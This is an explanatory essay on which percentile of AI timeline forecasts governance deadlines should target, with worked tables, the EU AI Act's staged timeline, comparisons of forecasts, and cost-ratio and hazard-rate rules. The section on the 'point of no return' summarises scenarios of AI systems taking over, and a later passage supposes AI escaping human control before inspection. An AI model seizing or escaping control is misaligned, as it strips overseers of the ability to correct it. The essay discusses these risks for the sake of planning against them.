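# Which Percentile of an AI Timeline Forecast Governance Deadlines Should Target

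## What does it mean to date a plan to a percentile of a forecast?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, called a milestone. Forecasters use several milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that matches the best human experts at nearly every mental task (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in one common usage), and superintelligence, which goes far beyond those experts. A careful forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the dates on which a milestone could arrive, instead of naming one date. This spread is called a timeline distribution.

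To date a plan to a percentile of a forecast is to choose its deadline by how much probability the forecast places before that date. AI governance needs single dates because a legislature has to write a day into a statute and a ministry has to decide in which budget year to hire inspectors. If F(t) is the forecast probability that an AI milestone has arrived by date t, the tenth percentile is the date at which F(t) = 0.10. A planner who has a measure ready at the tenth percentile accepts a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the measure is ready. A planner who aims for the fiftieth percentile, the median, accepts a 50% chance.

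### Reading a timeline distribution

The numbers below are invented. They stand for one forecaster's view, at the end of 2026, of when some milestone will arrive.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 12% | 22% |
| 2030 | 11% | 33% |
| 2031 | 9% | 42% |
| 2032 | 8% | 50% |
| 2033–2036 | 16% | 66% |
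| 2037–2046 | 16% | 82% |
| 2047–2066 | 12% | 94% |
| 2067–2106 | 6% | 100% |

The tenth percentile is the end of 2028, where the right-hand column reaches 10%. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2032. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. (The years 2033 to 2036 have more probability in total, but only 4% each.) The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. If arrivals fall evenly within each period, it is the middle of 2039.

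One forecast thus yields 2028, 2029, 2032 and 2039, depending on the statistic. These dates differ because the forecast has a long right tail. Arrival cannot happen earlier than today but could happen many decades from now, so probability is concentrated in the near years and declines slowly in the far ones. The chance of arrival is only 22% by the end of the most likely year and about 70% by the mean date. If the forecaster moved the last 6% of the probability eighty years further out, the mean would rise from 2039 to 2044, but the tenth percentile, mode and median would not change, because they don't depend on how far out the tail extends.

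Real forecasts have this shape too. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the AGI forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo puts only a 27% chance on AGI arriving by then. The median is 2030, and the ninetieth percentile lies beyond 2050. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave one reason for the long tail in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026). He expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow sharply in the 2030s, which would slow progress towards AGI if it has not arrived by then.

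Ord's account also shows that the mode depends on how wide the forecaster makes the intervals, which is a weakness in a planning target. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the most likely single year is 2028, which falls within the current US presidential term, but the next term is more likely than the current one (35% against 28%).

A worse problem with the mean is that advanced AI may never arrive, because of a war, a lasting ban or some unforeseen obstacle. If the forecaster relabels the last 6% in the table as "never", the mean is undefined, or infinite if "never" counts as infinitely late. Averaging only over the futures in which the milestone does arrive gives the middle of 2036, three years earlier than before, so a forecaster who had grown more doubtful would seem to expect AI sooner. The tenth percentile and the median don't change. A percentile is undefined only when it exceeds the total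 chance of arrival. For example, a forecaster who put 60% on "never" would have a tenth percentile but no median.

### Which date a deadline names

"We need rules by 2030" is ambiguous even when everyone accepts the same forecast. The speaker may mean that by then work on the rules should have started, a legislature should have adopted them, they should be in force, or they should be fully working, with trained staff and tested methods.

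The European Union's AI Act shows how far apart these dates can be. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first provisions apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models (which include large language models) from August 2025, and the last rules for high-risk systems from August 2028.

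Even a date of application does not guarantee readiness. Companies can gain a legal presumption that they comply with the Act by following harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Lawmakers gave the delay as one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The original Act applied those duties from 2 August 2026 to one group of systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Someone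 who predicted in 2021 that Europe would "have AI rules by 2024" would have been right about adoption and entry into force, but wrong by years about when the high-risk rules would apply.

A plan that has to protect people from a future AI system needs to be fully ready by the forecast date it targets. Planners can count back from that date to get the earlier ones. Lead time is the time from the decision to start a governance measure until the measure works. A measure with a four-year lead time that targets the median of the invented table, the end of 2032, has to start by the end of 2028.

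### The point of no return

A measure that is ready on the day the milestone arrives may still be too late. In the 2020 blog post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that people who worry about AI systems seizing control should plan around the "point of no return", when they lose the ability to reduce the risk by much. Kokotajlo thinks this point could come years before the events that forecasters usually track, such as the release of a superhuman AGI or a doubling of world output within four years.

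The post describes three ways this could happen. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The takeover might be years away, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that any attempt to slow development meets overwhelming political opposition. A movement that started earlier would have met less. In the third, AI that is good at persuasion and not much else has made public debate so tribal that no government will take AI risk seriously.

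Of these, the economic case bears most directly on law-making. A licensing bill that could have passed while the industry was small becomes impossible to pass, with no dramatic event to mark the change and perhaps before any milestone in any forecast. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. The timing probably also differs between measures, so an international treaty could become impossible to pass long before a rule protecting whistleblowers inside AI companies does.

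So a planner may need the distribution for the point of no return, which is earlier than the one for the milestone. If the gap were exactly two years in every possible future, each date in the invented table would move two years earlier. The median would fall at the end of 2030 and the tenth percentile at the end of 2026, which is when the imaginary forecaster is making the forecast.

In reality, the gap between the point of no return and a milestone would vary, so subtracting a typical gap from the milestone's tenth percentile gives only a rough date for the tenth percentile of the point of no return. Lifland gave an example with two other milestones in the AXRP interview. His median dates for AI that fully automates coding and for AGI are three years apart, but his median estimate of the time between the two events is about 1.25 years. The time until automated coding and the time from then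 until AGI both have long right tails, and the medians of such quantities do not add up to the median of the total. It would be better to ask forecasters about the point of no return directly.

Few have answered that question in public. Kokotajlo did in November 2020, giving a roughly 50% chance that the moment for action would come by 2030. His group, the AI Futures Project, later compiled his past views in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and included that statement in a list of median dates for AGI. Kokotajlo may well think the two dates are close together, but a planner who takes the list at face value would treat the moment for action as the moment AGI arrives.

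Ord handles the problem by choosing a milestone with planning in mind. Ord's "transformative AI" is, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals turned out to be wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because most plans should produce their benefits before it is crossed, but concedes that it is vague and that people may never agree on the year the world crossed it. A sharper milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, is easier to check, but planners would still have to work out how long before or after it their chance to act ends.

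### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Confusion between these statistics has already shaped public debate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. Many readers took the title as the date its authors expected. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

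When the *AI 2027* team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, explained at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This percentile ranks futures by speed, so on Alexander's reading the scenario is faster than about 80% of the others, and its arrival date falls near the 20th percentile, in the early tail of the date forecast.

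Newspapers then compounded the error. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that the *Guardian* and others had implied the authors were confident about 2027, and that several papers had compared the old mode with newer medians as if they were the same statistic. This comparison exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two years, from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year had moved less than that. Comparing the 2027 in the title with the 2030 median makes the delay look like three years.

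The year in a title can be a policy target rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because 2040 is a target here, it has no percentile.

### The candidate targets

There are three competing answers to which date a governance plan should aim for. The choice among them depends on how much worse it is to be late than early, and one can derive the best percentile from that comparison.

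Planners can aim for the median. In the invented table, that means being ready by the end of 2032, with an even chance of being too late.

Planners can aim for the early tail of the forecast, roughly the 10th to 20th percentile, and have the measure ready between the end of 2028 and late 2029. A measure ready by the end of 2028 has a one in ten chance of being late. It also has an even chance of being in place at least four years before the milestone, with whatever expense, loss of freedom or loss of credibility that brings.

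Or they can hedge, by staggering dates or dividing effort so that the plan works reasonably well whether AI arrives early or late. A government might have incident reporting and emergency powers ready by 2028 and take until 2032 to set up a full licensing system. Ord recommends that governments hedge more against early arrival than they do now. He points out that a plan built only for the most likely presidential term would leave a country unprotected if AI came sooner and would waste the extra years if it came later.

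## What dates do current forecasts give for the early tail and the median?

Forecasters whose medians differ by twenty years often differ by only two on the tenth percentile. In the table below, every stated tenth percentile falls between 2027 and 2029, while the medians range from 2027 to 2050.

### The forecasts side by side

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), which forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All the authors think it will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second is AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35–65% chance of arriving before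 2028, so their medians fall shortly before or after the end of 2027.

The Kokotajlo forecast that Forethought published earlier in 2026 was for a nearly identical milestone, with a tenth percentile of 2027 and a median of 2030. Ord's own forecast, in the same essay, is for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

The forecasting site Metaculus combines distributions submitted by its members. In August 2025, the community forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032. The site displays quartiles, and the lower one was November 2027, so the tenth percentile was earlier than that. By March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki.

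Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier the median had been 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a later median, 2050, from a newer panel of experts, but they answered a different question. It asked in what year most of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

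Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long argued for later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that starts when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

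| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | by 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | by 2027 | around the end of 2027 | – |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
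| Metaculus community, August 2025 | First general AI system | before November 2027 | July 2032 | after December 2041 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | – (20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029) | 2040 | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | – | 2050 | – |

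The shape of the distributions explains much of this pattern. Ord compared 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra and found the same curve in all three, stretched by different amounts. Stretching moves late dates much further than early ones. If the imaginary forecaster of the previous section doubled every waiting time, the median would move from the end of 2032 to the end of 2038, but the tenth percentile would move only from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. The choice of which forecaster to believe therefore matters more to a planner who aims for the median than to one who aims for the tenth percentile.

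But the agreement about the early tail is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters read one another and several of the rows describe different events.

The spread of opinion among forecasters also differs from a timeline distribution. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A planner who read 2040 as the ninetieth percentile of a forecast would badly underestimate the chance of a later arrival, because most respondents presumably think the machines could arrive much later than they expect.

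### How the milestone changes the date

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates depended heavily on how the question defined the milestone. For machines that could do every task, the median was 2047 and the tenth percentile 2027. For machines that could do every occupation, the median was 2116 and the tenth percentile 2037. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close, yet the medians are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it, so the difference in wording probably explains most of the gap.

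Forecasts for the same milestone also depend on how the question is worded. The survey asked some respondents for the year in which the chance of arrival would reach a given percentage, and others for the chance of arrival by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years. A ministry that asked experts "by what year is there a 10% chance?" could therefore get a different tenth percentile from one that asked "what is the chance by 2030?"

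Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and the stricter one also requires robotic skills. In July 2025 the community's median for the less strict question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was May 2027, about five years before the median for the stricter one.

AI's effects also lag behind its abilities. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the time when AI actually does half of them, and gives only a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years. A government preparing unemployment insurance needs to know when AI will do the work, but a government that wants to control who can use such a system needs to know when it will arrive, and may also need the earlier date when AI research is automated.

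### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Before then, its published notes implied some allowance for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed none. Part of the difference between its older and newer dates may therefore come from a change in what was being forecast.

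A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown needs a correction before it can serve as a prediction. Suppose it gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that companies or governments will slow development enough to push arrival past that date. The planner's probability of arrival by then is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the forecast's median is the planner's 40th percentile.

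Whether to make this correction depends on the policy. A retraining programme should use the corrected date, because that is when the planner expects AI to arrive. The uncorrected date is better for a law that lets officials halt a dangerous project, because such a law matters most if nothing else has slowed development.

### How far the dates move

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

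New test results caused some of this movement, and changes of judgement caused the rest. Both forecasters relied on the time horizon, a measure by the AI evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks, in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

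In 2025, the forecasts had shifted to later dates. Three of the *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards the later dates given by the forecasting company FutureSearch, before Kokotajlo and Lifland returned to earlier ones in 2026. The AI Futures Project's rebuilt model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). Between February and August 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from April 2030 to July 2032. One forecaster in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates, revised them after more thought, and conceded that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

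The biggest recent jump came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks studying progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as their historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was causing around 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI's help, which put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

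A deadline set in statute stays fixed when the forecast changes. Suppose a legislature takes two deadlines from the invented table, the end of 2028 (the tenth percentile) and the end of 2032 (the median). The forecaster then concludes that everything will take 75% as long. The median moves forward eighteen months, to mid-2031, about as far as Kokotajlo's median moved in that one quarter. The tenth percentile moves forward only six months, to mid-2028. But the chance that AI arrives before the earlier deadline rises from 10% to 18%, and before the later one from 50% to 58%.

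The early deadline needs a smaller correction than the median one, but the chance of arrival before the early deadline is now nearly double what its drafters accepted, and they have less time to amend the law. If the forecaster had instead predicted that everything would take a third longer, that chance would have fallen to 7%. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to publication, enough time for a forecast that changes every quarter to be revised about a dozen times.

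### Can anyone check the early tail?

The newest evidence is METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

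To date a milestone from this finding, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that counts as reaching it and the rate at which the horizon will keep growing. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, a little more than six doublings from 27 hours. At METR's new rate, models would reach it in autumn 2028. With Kokotajlo's earlier values, three years of work and a doubling every 5.5 months, the date would be mid-2030. A proper forecast would differ from both, because Kokotajlo requires 80% success, which would make the dates later, and AI's growing help with AI research could make them earlier. Still, replacing two values that Kokotajlo abandoned within a single quarter moves the date by almost two years. The early tail consists of the futures in which several such values favor an early date at once.

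The November update by Lifland and colleagues used a model that simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. They kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's values, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The kept simulations, which had been far out in the model's fast tail, gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

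The 1.7 is uncertain. METR's central estimate for the rise in Anthropic's test scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public version includes a curve that supports the 1.9, but outsiders have much less evidence for judging the 80% share, and therefore the 1.7.

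Informed readers drew different conclusions from the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he also thinks it is clearly a mistake to treat the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as negligible.

Track records give limited help in choosing among these forecasts. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in its survey were close to the 2025 results on most tests of AI ability, though the forecasters underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half. But respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy on next year's test scores does not show whose arrival date to trust. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd,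 2026) covers a slightly longer period and finds that most groups underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic.

The AI Futures forecasters adjusted for possible error in the wrong direction. In August, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly to cover unknown factors. Lifland also moved his dates later to cover possible mistakes in the model. Three months later, progress turned out to be faster than they had expected. This is one case, and the group's 2025 revisions went the other way, but it shows that caution about a model does not always justify a later date.

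Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99% probability and the first gave it 90%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by 10 to 1, but the deadline will already have passed.

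Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", its term for systems that surpass leading human experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. If no such system exists by then, Anthropic's prediction will have been wrong, but that alone won't show whether 6% was too high.

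## How do the costs of lateness and earliness fix the percentile?

A planner can choose a percentile without settling forecasters' disagreements about dates. If the costs of being early and of being late each grow at a constant rate, the best percentile depends only on the ratio of those rates. The planner then uses a forecast to convert that percentile into a date.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose planners have a measure ready on date d and need it from date T, which nobody knows in advance. T could be the arrival of a milestone or, better, the point of no return. If T falls after d, the measure is early, and each year of earliness costs E, which includes pay for inspectors who have little to inspect, compliance work, and products that companies hold back. If T falls before d, the measure is late, and each year of lateness costs L, the harm that the measure would have prevented in that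 year.

Now let the planners move d one day later. With probability F(d), AI has already arrived, and they pay for one more day of lateness. With probability 1 − F(d), it has not, and they save one day of earliness. Counted per year of postponement, the expected cost changes by

L × F(d) − E × (1 − F(d))

In the near years F(d) is small, so the change is negative and postponement pays. F(d) grows as d moves later, so the change eventually turns positive, and from then on every further day costs more than it saves. Expected cost is lowest where the change is zero, which is where

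F(d) = E / (E + L)

Under this cost-ratio rule, if a year of lateness is as bad as a year of earliness, F(d) is one half and planners should aim for the median. If lateness is four times as bad, they should aim for the 20th percentile, and if it is nine times as bad, the 10th. Conversely, a planner who defends the 10th percentile is committed to the view that a year of lateness is nine times as bad as a year of earliness.

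These are the expected costs of three deadlines from the invented table of arrival chances, where one unit is the cost of being one year early.

| Measure ready by | Expected years early | Expected years late | Cost if L = E | Cost if L = 4E | Cost if L = 9E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 (10th percentile) | 10.61 | 0.090 | 10.7 | 11.0 | **11.4** |
| End of October 2029 (20th) | 9.90 | 0.215 | 10.1 | **10.8** | 11.8 |
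| End of 2032 (50th) | 7.88 | 1.360 | **9.2** | 13.3 | 20.1 |

The lowest cost in each column, in bold, is at the date the rule gives. The expected earliness is large because the forecast has a long right tail. A longer tail would add the same number of years to the expected earliness of every deadline, so the best dates would not change.

Underestimating the ratio is worse than overestimating it. A planner who aims for the median when lateness is nine times as costly loses 8.7 units more than necessary, compared with 1.5 units for one who aims for the tenth percentile when the two costs are equal. Someone who thinks ratios of one and nine are equally likely should use their average, five, which gives the 17th percentile, or July 2029.

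### Where the rule comes from

Inventory theory has the same result, called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. Suppose a paper costs 90 cents and sells for a dollar. Each paper too few loses 10 cents of profit, and each paper too many loses 90 cents. The vendor should stock the tenth percentile of demand, because 10 / (10 + 90) is 0.1. Buying too many papers corresponds to setting a deadline too late. The problem seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies a weather forecasting version to people who decide how much protection to buy. Their best level of protection is the percentile that matches their own ratio of protection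 costs to losses.

Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, identified the full class of costs for which a percentile, or quantile, is the best single number to act on. This class is wider than the steady costs used above. For example, E and L may both change from year to year, as long as the ratio between them stays the same.

Costs outside that class can give a very different answer. If costs grow with the square of the error, equally on both sides, the best date is the mean, which is mid-2039 in the invented table. *Optimal departure time choices as quantiles and expectiles* (2025) compares the two kinds of cost for travellers and finds that squared costs with unequal weights lead to a different statistic, the expectile. With lateness weighted nine times as heavily, the table's expectile falls in late January 2032, when the chance of arrival is 43%. It falls that late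 because the table has a long tail, and squaring makes a measure that is sixty years early 3,600 times as costly as one that is a year early. Few governance costs grow this way. An inspectorate's budget is much the same in its tenth year as in its second, so steady costs are the more reasonable starting point.

### What commuters do

Commuters face the same choice every morning. Work starts at a fixed time and the length of the journey is uncertain, so they must decide how much time to allow. *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) uses Small's 1982 estimates that arriving early costs commuters $3.90 an hour and arriving late costs them $15.21 an hour. If those were the only costs, commuters would minimize their expected cost by accepting a 3.90 / (3.90 + 15.21), or 20%, chance of being late.

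Fosgerau and Karlström, in *The value of reliability* (2010), rounded the estimated costs of earliness and lateness to one and four. They showed that, for any fixed spread of journey times, a commuter with these costs should accept being late one day in five. A government with the same preferences would aim for the 20th percentile. Zang, Batley and colleagues still use the unrounded costs, converted to 0.065 and 0.254 per minute, in the numerical examples of *Reliability premium* (January 2026).

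Noland and Small also imagined a commuter with flexible hours, for whom being an hour late and being an hour early are equally bad. This commuter's best plan is to be late half the time. In one of their examples, unexpected delays are mostly short but occasionally long, with a standard deviation of ten minutes. The flexible commuter allows about seven minutes for them, compared with nearly eighteen for the ordinary commuter.

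Economists can estimate these costs for commuters because people commute every day and their choices can be observed. No government has chosen between early and late AI laws often enough for anyone to estimate its costs this way, so a planner has to argue for a ratio of the two costs instead of measuring it.

### When missing the date is one fixed loss

Part of the ordinary commuter's caution comes from a fixed cost of being late at all, which the 1982 estimates put at 58 cents. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls this kind of situation a "deadline", where delay does little or no harm up to some point and then a great deal at once, and distinguishes it from "urgency", where the harm grows with every moment. Adding the 58 cents lowers the commuter's optimal chance of being late from 20% to 17% when the standard deviation of the delays is ten minutes, and to 15% when it is five. The effect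 is larger when traffic is more predictable because a few extra minutes then reduce the chance of lateness more.

In many arguments about advanced AI, the loss is of the deadline kind. If AI systems escape human control before a government can inspect them, an inspectorate that opens a year later is no better than one that opens five years later. Let K be this fixed loss, and let E be the yearly cost of earliness as before. The best date then depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in the next period given that AI has not arrived yet, rather than on the total chance of arrival by the deadline.

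*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of rules for slowing AI development, explains how hazard rates add up. Gan models the hazard of a catastrophe, but the arithmetic is the same for an arrival. A hazard of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the chance that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened.

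A forecast can also be converted to hazard rates by dividing each year's probability by the probability remaining at the start of that year. The invented forecaster puts 12% on 2029, and 90% remains at the start of that year, so the hazard for 2029 is 12 / 90, or 13.3%.

| Year | Chance of arrival in the year, if AI has not arrived before |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 6.3% |
| 2029 | 13.3% |
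| 2030 | 14.1% |
| 2031 | 13.4% |
| 2032 | 13.8% |
| 2033–2036 | about 9% a year |
| 2037–2046 | about 6% a year |
| 2047–2066 | about 5% a year |

Suppose AI has not arrived and planners are deciding whether to leave a measure for one more year. Waiting saves them E. It also exposes them to the loss K with probability h, the hazard for that year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as E is greater than h × K, that is, while

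h < E / K

Calculus also gives this rule, known as the hazard-rate rule. If f(d) is the probability per year at date d, postponing the measure changes the expected cost by K × f(d) − E × (1 − F(d)) per year. Setting this to zero and rearranging gives f(d) / (1 − F(d)) = E / K, where the left-hand side is the hazard rate.

K has to be the loss that the measure would avert, which may be much smaller than the loss people fear. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a licensing law would lower its chance from 10% to 8%, K for that law is 2. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026), a study of how systems of AI agents should schedule their own improvement, derives a similar threshold for acting on a warning. The threshold falls as the avoidable loss grows and rises with the loss from a false alarm. If acting early avoids no loss, no probability is high enough to justify it.

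If going without a measure would be as bad as having it fifteen years early, the threshold E / K is 1/15, or 6.7%. The hazard is below this in 2027 and 2028 and far above it in 2029, so the measure should be ready by the end of 2028. The expected cost is then 12.1 units, compared with 12.5 if the measure were ready today and 15 if it were never adopted. If going without it were as bad as having it thirty years early, the threshold would be 3.3%, below even the 2027 hazard, and the measure should be ready immediately.

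If the loss were worth only ten years, the threshold would be 10%. The hazard also crosses that level at the start of 2029, so the rule again gives the end of 2028. But that date has an expected cost of 11.6 units, compared with 10 for never adopting the measure. The hazard-rate rule only finds a date that is better than those just before and after it, so planners need to check separately whether the measure is worth adopting at all.

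### Now or never

The rule picks a good date only where the hazard is rising. Where the hazard is falling, the date at which it equals E / K is the worst one, because planners who adopt a measure then have gone without it through the riskiest years and adopt it just as the risk drops below the level that would justify it. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) reports the same pattern in the related problem of how long to let a task run before restarting it, where a critical point is a minimum if the hazard is rising and a maximum if it is falling.

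If a falling hazard is already below the threshold, it will stay below, so planners have the same reason to wait every year and never adopt the measure. If it is still above the threshold, they should adopt the measure now or not at all. Adopting it now costs E for every year until AI arrives, so they compare E times the average remaining wait with K.

The invented forecaster's hazard falls after 2032. A real forecaster's hazard might fall because of the slowdown that Lifland expects in the 2030s. Suppose again that the loss is worth fifteen years of earliness, and that AI has not arrived by the end of 2028. The average remaining wait is then 11.8 years, which is less than 15, so planners should adopt the measure. If they do nothing and AI has still not arrived by the end of 2032, the average remaining wait grows to 15.8 years, because AI's failure to arrive while the hazard was high makes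 a very late arrival more likely. That is slightly more than 15, so they should no longer adopt the measure, even though the loss it would prevent is just as large.

That result depends on counting the measure's burden every year until AI arrives, possibly in 2106, but a legislature can end the measure sooner. If a government could easily repeal the measure, it could decide year by year and keep it in force only while the hazard was above the threshold. In this example, it would adopt the measure for 2029 and consider repeal around 2037. An expiry date in the original law would have a similar effect.

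### Why an unlimited loss settles nothing

Some models of commuting rule out late arrival, which Noland and Small point out amounts to an infinite penalty for lateness. A commuter can avoid ever being late by always allowing for the longest possible delay, but if delays have no upper limit, no departure time guarantees punctuality.

An argument that treats human extinction as infinitely bad also makes missing a governance deadline infinitely bad. With an infinite L, the cost-ratio rule gives the zeroth percentile, the earliest date at which AI could arrive. With an infinite K, the hazard-rate threshold is zero, so planners should have the measure in place at once if there is any chance of arrival.

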